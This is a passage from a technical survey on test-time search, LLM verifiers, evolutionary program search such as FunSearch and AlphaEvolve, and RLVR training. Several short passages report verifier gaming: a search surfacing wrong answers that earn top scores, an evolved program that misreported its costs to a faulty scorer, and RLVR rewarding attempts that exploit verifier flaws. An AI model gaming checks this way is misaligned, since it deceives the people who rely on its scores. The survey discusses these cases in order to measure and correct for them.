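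When the verifier is a reward model, the system returns the highest-scoring candidate. Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all acceptable-looking answers. It is still a ceiling on accuracy, but it depends on how often the reward model gives its top scores to wrong answers.

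When a judge returns a verdict rather than a score, the obvious way to use more compute is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. By the odds formula, this raises the ceiling only if it increases s/f. Iyengar tested it with eight judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

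Combining different kinds of weak verifier can improve answer selection, but not on every benchmark. In Iyengar's comparison, Weaver, which merges the outputs of many judges and reward models into one score, chose correct answers 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, against about 81% for judges alone. On GPQA it chose correctly about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

Changing the question a judge votes on can help more than adding votes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two ways of using 16 votes to reject flawed proofs of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, while rejecting at most about 5% of valid ones. The first method voted on whether the whole proof was correct. Some valid proofs received all 16 votes against them, so no threshold met the target, and the method rejected none of the 58 invalid proofs.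 The second method proposed specific errors and voted on whether each was serious. It rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones.

A verifier also can't pick the better of two attempts if it gives them the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, an ordinary judge did this in 27% of comparisons between Terminal-Bench attempts. Averaging all the scores the model could give, weighted by the probability it assigned to each, removed the ties. One evaluation of this kind was about as accurate as 16 ordinary ones.

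### Why a larger pool can make selection easier

Zhao and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Stroebl and colleagues. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem, check each solution many times, and return the one with the highest average score. When the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

| Problems | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Self-verification of 200 |
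|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Part of this improvement came from higher coverage. To isolate the rest, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions where at least one solution in the pool was correct. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier could wrongly accept. They call this effect implicit scaling.

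Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in quality. Some reach the right answer with a gap in the argument, and the verifier gives them lower marks. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with a complete argument, which earns a higher mark. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions was correct, and 124 gave the same wrong answer, 1, which a majority vote would have chosen. The verifier gave the correct solution 98% and each of those 124 at most 36%.

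Comparing solutions also helps, because models often overlook an error when they read a solution alone but can recognise it when shown where to look. The point where two solutions diverge is a good place to look, since at least one of them has usually gone wrong there. Adding the paired comparisons raised the MATH result from 457 to 467.

The two studies are compatible because they chose answers differently. Unit tests only pass or fail a program, so an incorrect program that passes is as likely to be returned as any one correct program. Averaged marks rank the solutions, so a larger pool lets the system select one with a higher mark. This works only while the top marks go mostly to correct solutions. If a few wrong solutions can earn top marks, a large enough search will find them, which is the basis of verifier gaming. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200 solutions in their main comparison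 and ran it only once because of the expense. With 15 AIME problems, a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

### Dividing the budget between attempts and checks

Zhao and colleagues used up to 50 checks per solution in their analysis of pool size, so checking took far more model calls than solving. Whether that many checks are worth the money depends on the task. Iyengar found that when each check costs as much as an attempt, one check per answer came within 0.1 points of the best plan on MATH-500, on average across budgets. On GPQA, one check per answer fell 2.6 points short of the best plan, and nine checks fell 3.8 points short.

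The verifier's strictness should also depend on the number of attempts. In Iyengar's data from a software agent, one attempt fixed 32.5% of issues. Requiring that attempt to pass a model judge lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to return. The best plan used no judge for one attempt, a lenient judge for two, and a stricter judge for four or more.

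Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes these choices using a small pilot with known correct answers. It estimates how p, s and f vary between problems and how often different models fail on the same ones, then predicts the success of each possible plan. On new problems, its plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. On MATH, for example, a single attempt with the strongest model exceeded the smallest budgets.

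The balance changes again when a check is decisive but takes a lot of time or resources, like a long experiment or a slow proof check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies systems that rank candidates with an easily computed score, then decide at each step whether to send one to the final verifier or generate another.

In practice, most of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring answer comes early. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 collections of scored answers. In the median collection, accuracy came within about 3 percentage points of its best by the tenth attempt. The remaining differences are small enough for noise to matter, so choosing the number of attempts with the highest measured accuracy tends to favor a lucky result. A safe choice needs error margins that hold for every number of attempts at once.

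Establishing such margins takes many answers. For 100 questions and 1 to 64 attempts at each, drawing the curve takes 6,400 answers. Certifying every point to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 192,000 answers by a standard method. In a new study, Sarkar and Baichoo reduced this to 79,133 by returning to every question in each round. Most of the uncertainty in the standard method comes from which questions it draws, and this does not matter if the benchmark is a fixed list. Few published curves are likely to be based on this many answers, so small differences between neighbouring numbers of attempts deserve little weight.

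### Whether better models make better verifiers

If checking is the bottleneck, a natural remedy is to use a better model as the judge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that better solvers were generally more accurate judges. But an accurate judge can still add little, for instance if nearly all the answers it sees are already correct. Lu and colleagues therefore measured the *verifier gain*, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy on one attempt. For a single problem, this is the ceiling minus p.

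By this measure, better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than worse ones did. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a related model had written it. Models accepted more of each other's errors when their solutions were more alike, and the gains were largest when the solver and judge came from different families. A judge that makes different mistakes may therefore be more useful than one that is slightly more accurate. Another reason for the small gains is that newer models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

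Verifier gains also depended on the task. They were larger for sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model gained nothing by filtering its own answers to factual questions.

The solver's skill also affects how much a given judge can help. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), with GPT-4o judging every solver, those of weak to medium ability gained the most and closed much of the gap to stronger ones. Presumably the weakest solvers produced too few correct answers to choose from, and the strongest made few errors to remove.

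Newer models write better verifiers. On Yin and colleagues' scale, where 0 is no better than always giving the same verdict and 100 is perfect, GPT-5.1 scored 22, GPT-5.6 Sol 53 and GPT-6 Astra 62. Extra reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking did not improve steadily with parameter count among the open models it tested.

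Solving and checking also seem to draw on some of the same ability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to judge their own solutions improved at solving problems about as much as models trained only to solve them, and their reasoning was much shorter. So when a model picks the best of its own attempts, the gain from search depends partly on the model's competence. If a developer upgrades the solver and the judge together, the overall score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better attempts and how much from better selection.

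## Search that builds on earlier candidates

The best-known guided search systems evolve computer programs and have improved on the previous best answers to several open mathematical problems. But putting earlier candidates in the prompt makes each attempt more expensive, so guidance is worthwhile only if it improves results more than spending the same money on additional independent attempts would.

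### One cycle of the loop

The simplest example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). One of its tasks was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

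A person first writes an evaluation function, which checks that a set is valid and returns its size, and a skeleton program, which builds a set one point at a time. At each step, the skeleton adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns priorities, which initially gives every point the same priority.

The system stores a population of working programs with their scores, divided into "islands" that evolve separately. To choose parents, it picks an island at random and then two programs from that island. It groups the island's programs by their scores on the test inputs and picks a group with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. A group that scores 10 points higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked when T is 10, and about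 150 times as likely when T is 2. T falls as an island fills up and then resets. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be picked.

The prompt then contains the two parents, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the first line of a version 2, which the model completes. The evaluation function runs the new program, and the system discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set. Otherwise the system adds the program and its score to its parents' island, and the cycle repeats. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island, which keeps the whole search from getting stuck on one approach that has stopped improving.

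*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a later DeepMind system that follows the same cycle with fewer restrictions. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines. The model usually returns its edits as passages to find and replace. Its prompt can include research papers as well as the scores and output of earlier programs. The system can evaluate candidates in stages, dropping weak ones before the compute-intensive tests. Novikov and colleagues used a fast model for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones.

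### What the model and the loop each supply

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a large study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, likens the cycle to natural selection, with the model supplying the variation and the evaluator measuring fitness. Traditional genetic programming, which predates language models, evolved programs by making random changes from a list of permitted edits, and an expert had to design a good list for each problem. A language model doesn't need such a list because it has learned from human code which changes are likely to run and make sense.

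FunSearch seems to have needed little from its model beyond varied, valid programs and an occasional interesting idea. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model mainly contributed these and made little use of the problem's context. Their results took about a million samples and did not depend much on which model they used. The search loop saved each small gain so that later edits could start from it.

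The model contributes more in AlphaEvolve than in FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples are enough for AlphaEvolve and that stronger models improve its results, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger models. The search loop still matters, since AlphaEvolve made 15 edits to the program behind its matrix results. Those results include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

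The evolved programs also do some of the searching. On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs instead of answers, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. A single program could therefore examine a huge number of constructions without another model call, so a count of model calls leaves out much of the search.

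People also contribute to these searches. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide the system to valid solutions.

Guided search can still fail, and it may need many independent runs to succeed. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the 512-point cap set. If each run counts as one attempt, the chance of success per attempt, p, is about 3%, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 100 runs.

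### Simple sampling on the same budget

These results do not show how much the loop helped, because they were not compared with results from simpler methods on the same budget. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made that comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They tested three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per problem on each method and using Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same plain prompts throughout.

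ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system designed to need few attempts, was the most elaborate method. It has islands, filters for near-duplicate programs and dozens of settings. Another method was independent sampling, with up to 2,000 programs per problem. A third, which Gideoni and colleagues call sequential conditioned sampling, was between these two in complexity. It has the model write 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, regardless of score, puts them and their scores in the next prompt, and repeats. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch.

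Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so another run might have changed some of the results.

The simple methods did not do equally well, though. In the paper's results, independent sampling beat the record from before AlphaEvolve on two problems, while ShinkaEvolve and sequential conditioned sampling each beat it on four. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The old record was 2.634. Independent sampling reached 2.632, sequential conditioned sampling 2.6359 and ShinkaEvolve 2.6360. Sequential conditioned sampling is a crude form of guided search, so the study gives some evidence that showing the model earlier programs helps, but little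 evidence that elaborate rules for choosing those programs help any further.

Results in other areas also depend on the task. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling did so in only two. Both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve in eight of ten programming contests on hard optimisation problems, with just 50 programs per method. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's strictly sequential search may have pursued poor approaches, or that its small edits used up too many of the 50 attempts.

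A $20 budget is also far below what some discoveries need. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch it, one more than the previous record. None of the $20 searches got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, and the comparison doesn't show which made the difference. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple loop competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

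### Prompts and problem formulation

The plain prompts mattered because a prompt can contain much of the answer. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem gives the best known result and suggests putting larger circles near the centre, using the corners, and fitting the radii with a particular optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in 3 of 3 runs with these hints and in 1 of 3 without them. If the hints had no effect, four successes among the six runs would still include all three runs with hints one time in five, so the experiment alone is only weak evidence.

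The hints did not help other methods. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential conditioned sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct errors they had seen their system make. A published comparison that gives each method a different prompt may therefore measure the prompts as much as the methods.

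Changing the problem's formulation had a larger and more consistent effect. One of the nine problems is to find a function that minimizes a certain quantity, which gives an upper bound on a constant in Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods searched among functions built from four standard polynomials, and all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20, every method found 0.3482. The researchers' change lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the search had.

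Each formulation also limits how good a result can be. When Gideoni and colleagues restricted the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at the same total, 2.514. On several of these problems, any reasonable search came close to the formulation's limit. Once that happens, a better loop or more attempts cannot help. Further progress requires changing what the programs are allowed to produce, and in these systems a person usually makes that change.

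### Comparing by runs and by tokens

Researchers usually compare evolutionary systems by running each one once, or perhaps three times, for a fixed number of steps. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Evolution or Illusion?* by running three systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with GPT-5 mini. They ran each system 40 times per task, with 200 iterations in each independent run, or "seed". From these runs, they calculated the expected best score for any number of seeds and iterations.

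The ranking of the systems often depended on the number of seeds. On Cloudcast, a task about copying data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX was the worst of the three with one seed and the best with forty. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve led on this problem with one seed, and EvoX led with forty. This can happen because a single seed measures a system's typical result, while the best of forty depends on its rare good ones, so a system with erratic results can be a poor choice for one run but a good choice for many.

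The forty-seed ranking is also uncertain, because it compares only the single best program from each system. On Cloudcast, EvoX's lead may come partly from a faulty scorer, since the same team later found that the top EvoX program on that task had misreported its costs. The Heilbronn reversal is more trustworthy because that scorer checks the output directly, but the margin is under 1%.

The best way to divide a budget between seeds and iterations also varied. Given about 800 attempts on PRISM, a task about placing language models on shared chips, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict the best division without trying many.

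In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared the three systems with independent sampling. Earlier comparisons had usually given both sides the same number of attempts. An attempt by one of these systems used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, and some attempts take several model calls. An independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. Equal numbers of attempts had therefore given the three systems about six times as many tokens on average.

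The table shows how much higher guided search scored when both methods used the same number of tokens. Oved and colleagues removed programs that exploited flaws in the scorers before making this comparison. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23–28% | 17–26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1–4% | 1–7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
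| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | 53–59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 2–4% | 15–25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | about 0% | 6–15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, guided search won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 task-system pairs. The other three all involved the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the advantage of evolutionary search is often an accounting artefact. Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal attempts lowered the average advantage from about 9% to 7%. Most of the advantages were already small before this correction, and making six times as many independent attempts brought little improvement.

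The comparison also favours sampling, as Oved and colleagues point out. They had only 8,000 independent attempts per task, so they could compare the methods only up to budgets that used about a fifth of the guided search they had recorded. At that point, doubling the number of independent attempts added between nothing and 3.6%, while guided search was still improving. Guided search would therefore probably have a larger advantage at larger budgets.

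A small percentage gain can also matter a great deal when the aim is a new record. AlphaEvolve raised the record on the circle problem from 2.634 to 2.6359, a gain of 0.07%. By that standard, a 4% advantage on circle packing is large, though it would hardly matter to someone who only wants a decent arrangement.

The Gemini 2.5 Flash results are the biggest obstacle to a general conclusion. With that model, guided search won all nine comparisons, by an average of 30%. The average was 31% with equal attempts, so token accounting explains almost none of the difference between the models. Oved and colleagues conclude that the value of guided search depends on the model as well as the task.

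### Better loops or better models

Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that a good search loop can replace an expensive model. The paper's evolutionary system, also called LEVI, begins by having a model write a set of deliberately different programs, and it keeps even those with low scores. Its archive sorts programs by features such as length, number of loops and scores on individual tests, and stores only the best program of each kind. A small model makes about 90% of the edits. A larger model makes the rest, and it sees good programs of several kinds and has to propose a new kind.

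LEVI had the best score on six of seven tasks in computer systems research. It spent $4.50 on most of them, compared with $15 to $30 for published runs of other systems that used leading models. A more controlled test gave LEVI and three other systems the same 30-billion-parameter model and 750 evaluations. On transaction scheduling, LEVI averaged 67.6 over three runs, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

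These results compare evolutionary systems with one another and don't show whether simple sampling would have done as well, so they don't necessarily contradict those of Gideoni and colleagues. LEVI's most important component is its varied starting programs. Without them, its score on a task about renting cheap, interruptible computers fell from 50.2 to 42.3, close to the score before any optimisation. Independent sampling also avoids relying on a single start, because each attempt begins afresh. Many evolutionary systems start from one program, so LEVI may partly be fixing a weakness that independent sampling doesn't have.

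LEVI's own tests also limit the claim about models. On transaction scheduling with a $0.50 budget, LEVI scored slightly higher without the larger model (67.4 against 64.7). But on balancing load between chips, the small model alone stopped at 57.2 with programs that all had the same structure, while the full system reached 63.9 with kinds of program that the small model never found. A small model can refine a good design, but finding a different one may require a stronger model.

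*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of model size. The model marked parts of its program as adjustable and listed alternatives for each. Three adjustable parts with three alternatives each make 27 programs, and some of the model's outputs described about 10¹⁵. An ordinary algorithm then searched these variants using their scores, without calling the model again.

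Zhai and colleagues tried six models, from 7 billion to 400 billion parameters, on a problem about sending signals that can still be told apart despite noise. They ran each model three times and counted the calls needed to match the best known result. Five models succeeded every time, averaging between about 800 and 2,100 calls, and the smallest model needed the fewest. The sixth, with 8 billion parameters, failed all three times because it often did not follow the instructions for marking adjustable parts.

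The experiment makes it unlikely that model size matters greatly on this problem, but it could easily miss a moderate effect. One model took 736 calls in one run and 4,199 in another, so an average of three runs is very uncertain. The prompt also specified which relationships between coordinates to examine, so the models had less to discover. The same kind of hint complicates X-evolve's comparison with FunSearch. X-evolve found the 512-point cap set in 3 of 5 runs, compared with 4 of 140 for FunSearch, but its prompt mentioned the relationship between mirrored coordinates, a feature of the program that FunSearch had discovered.

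Stronger models seem to matter more near the limit of what is possible. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without creating any three rows and three columns whose nine intersections are all ones. They settled the exact maximum for three grid sizes, for under $30 each. They found that cheap models could write a good basic program, but that getting close to the known upper limits required a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They observed this while developing the method, and it was not a controlled comparison, because the stronger model worked mainly on programs that the cheaper ones had already improved.

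All these systems leave the model unchanged and keep what they have learned in the archive and the prompt. TTT-Discover, a method from 2026, instead adapts the model's weights to the problem during the search, a difference from AlphaEvolve that Bhan and colleagues point out. A prompt has room for only a few earlier programs, while training can in principle draw on thousands. If the training works, p rises for the problem at hand, and the search itself produces some of the competence that later attempts rely on. The method requires access to the model's weights and extra computation for training, all spent on a single problem.

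### When guidance should pay

A simple calculation shows when saving partial progress is worth the cost. Suppose a solution needs m improvements, and the model has probability q of making each one when it tries. An independent attempt has to make all of them at once, so p = q^m and success takes 1/q^m attempts on average. A loop that saves each improvement needs about m/q attempts. If a guided attempt costs r times as much as an independent one, the loop is cheaper when

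r · m · q^(m−1) < 1

If r = 6, as in the token measurements, and q = 0.1, the loop uses six times as many tokens as independent sampling when there is one improvement to make. With two improvements, it still uses slightly more. With three, it uses less than a fifth as many, and with 15, independent sampling would need 10¹⁵ attempts while the loop needs about 150. This fits Oved and colleagues' explanation of the Heilbronn results, that editing a good program keeps producing improvements on that problem, while on the other four a new program is almost as good.

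The calculation assumes that the score rises with every improvement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend FunSearch for problems with a score that measures small gains, and consider theorem proving unsuitable because a proof usually either passes or fails. With a pass-or-fail verifier, a nearly correct candidate gets the same score as a hopeless one. Sometimes people can create a finer score. Bhan and colleagues had each program produce a second grid that was allowed to break the rule, and gave more credit for fewer violations relative to the number of ones. The search could then build on near misses that a strict check would have rejected.

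A loop can also get stuck if every route to a better solution first passes through worse ones. Islands, restarts and LEVI's archive of low-scoring but unusual programs reduce this risk, but they use some attempts that do not build on the current best.

If the score is noisy, the loop may also save changes that were merely lucky. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions, and scored each design on 90 answers. The winning designs were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on new questions, and all did worse on them than a human-designed majority vote. On repeated evaluation, ShinkaEvolve's design was no better than the one from independent sampling.

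Finally, the value of a loop depends on the model's competence. If a better model raises q from 0.1 to 0.9, an independent attempt makes all 15 improvements about 21% of the time, so success takes about five attempts. The loop needs about 17 attempts, each at six times the price, so it costs roughly 20 times as much overall. A loop that is necessary with one model can therefore waste money with its successor, unless people also move on to problems that need more steps.

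## Training that turns search into skill

A developer can train a model on the results of its own searches. If this works, the model's chance of success on each attempt, p, rises, and one attempt may do what once took a hundred.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and had no human games to copy. Its network learned to predict the moves its search chose (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

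The program's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation started from the current position and repeatedly chose the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average outcome of earlier simulations that used the move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. The bonus steers simulations towards promising moves that the search has barely explored. When a simulation reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the program updated the averages for the moves that led there.

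The program then picked its move according to how often the simulations had tried each one. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its predictions closer to the actual results of the games.

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055, so search added more than 2,000 points. But the network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics chips.

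The two ratings don't cleanly separate the search's contribution from the network's, because the search relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of training because every finished game has a winner, so even random play gives the network something to learn from. By contrast, a language model may fail every attempt at a hard problem.

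### How RLVR learns from attempts

In RLVR, attempts at problems with checkable answers take the place of games. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes briefly. The model makes a group of G attempts at each problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

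advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A success has a larger effect when it is rare. If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If seven are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of only 0.38.

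If all eight attempts fail, though, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability that a group contains both successes and failures:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

When reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a problem against the average for its group, and attempts simply pass or fail, the model learns from a group only if some attempts pass and others fail. In a group of eight, the chance of this is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time, but only 0.8% if it solves it one time in a thousand. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves some of the time.

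The reward also applies only to the attempt as a whole, so every step of a correct solution gets the same credit, including false starts and mistakes that didn't affect the result. An attempt that passes by exploiting a flaw in the verifier gets full credit too.

### What RLVR adds to the base model

RLVR clearly improves results on a single attempt. The dispute is over what else it does, and it involves three claims of increasing strength:

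- **RLVR makes success cheaper.** A problem that took the base model 100 attempts on average might now take two.
- **RLVR makes new problems solvable at a realistic budget.** These are problems that the base model would almost certainly fail even with hundreds or thousands of attempts.
- **RLVR creates abilities that the base model lacked at any budget.** Sampling cannot establish this, because no number of failures distinguishes a tiny p from zero.

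AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond its starting point. Most of the evidence on whether RLVR has done the same for language models comes from comparing pass@k before and after training. Results at k = 1 show whether the model succeeds more often on a single attempt, and results at large k show whether it can solve problems it previously couldn't solve within k attempts.

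Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, testing models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its RLVR version's with 128 attempts per problem.

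An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model has a 0.3 chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 0.01 chance of solving the other, and RLVR changes these to 0.8 and 0.0001. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 15.5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model solves 96% of such problems on average and the RLVR model only 51%, because it almost never solves the harder one.

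Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce, and that the trained model loses some others. They also found that the RLVR models' solutions were already fairly probable under the base models. In their experiments, a model could gain new kinds of reasoning from distillation, which means training on solutions written by a stronger model. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and its crossing curves became the main evidence in the dispute.

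The base models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, after leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although six AIME problems is a very small sample.

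### Stricter scoring, longer training and outside help

Yang (2026) summarises two replies to this conclusion in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. Wen and colleagues count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are valid, and argue that RLVR does improve reasoning. This scoring would remove any advantage the base model gets from guessing. Liu and colleagues argue that the earlier training was too short and too narrow. They trained a model called ProRL for longer and on more varied tasks, and report that the range of problems it could solve expanded.

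Longer training could plausibly do this because what a model learns from moderately hard problems may help it on harder ones. If its chance of solving a very hard problem on one attempt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts will contain a success about 1.6% of the time, and the model can start learning from that problem directly. A short training run might stop before this happens.

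Cai and colleagues tried a more direct remedy for problems where every attempt fails. They made 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the limit of what the model could solve. A stronger teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the original model trained on those solutions before ordinary GRPO. The researchers repeated the process three times.

Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

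These results suggest that training can help a model solve new problems within a realistic number of attempts, but they don't show that RLVR can do this alone. The teacher's solutions supplied information from outside the model, and the study had no comparison group given those solutions without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also solved only 15% of MATH-500 problems on one attempt, which is oddly low for a model already trained for long reasoning. Many of its answers may have been cut off or wrongly formatted, so part of the improvement could come from learning to finish an answer properly. Ordinary RLVR also had inconsistent effects, raising pass@256 by 24 points in one case and lowering it by 18 in another.

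### Which crossovers are real

A crossing on a graph may be due to chance. Pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so a few unlucky problems can pull down a whole stretch of the curve. Yang calculated the difference in pass@k between the two models on the same problems and drew a band that should contain the entire true difference curve 95% of the time. A crossover counts only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

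Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models, and all four appeared to fall behind their base models somewhere between 25 and 74 attempts. But only one of the nine passed the test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from that group of four. It barely passed, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models.

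These crossovers are unproven but may still be real, because the test often had little chance of detecting an effect this small. For ProRL with a 16,000-token limit, Yang estimates that the test would confirm a real crossover of the expected size only 14% of the time, even with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each. Adding problems would help much more than adding attempts per problem, because the difference at high attempt counts depends on a few percent of the problems.

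The token limit turned out to matter as much as the statistics. Base models tend to write longer or less disciplined answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts, and an attempt without a final answer counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

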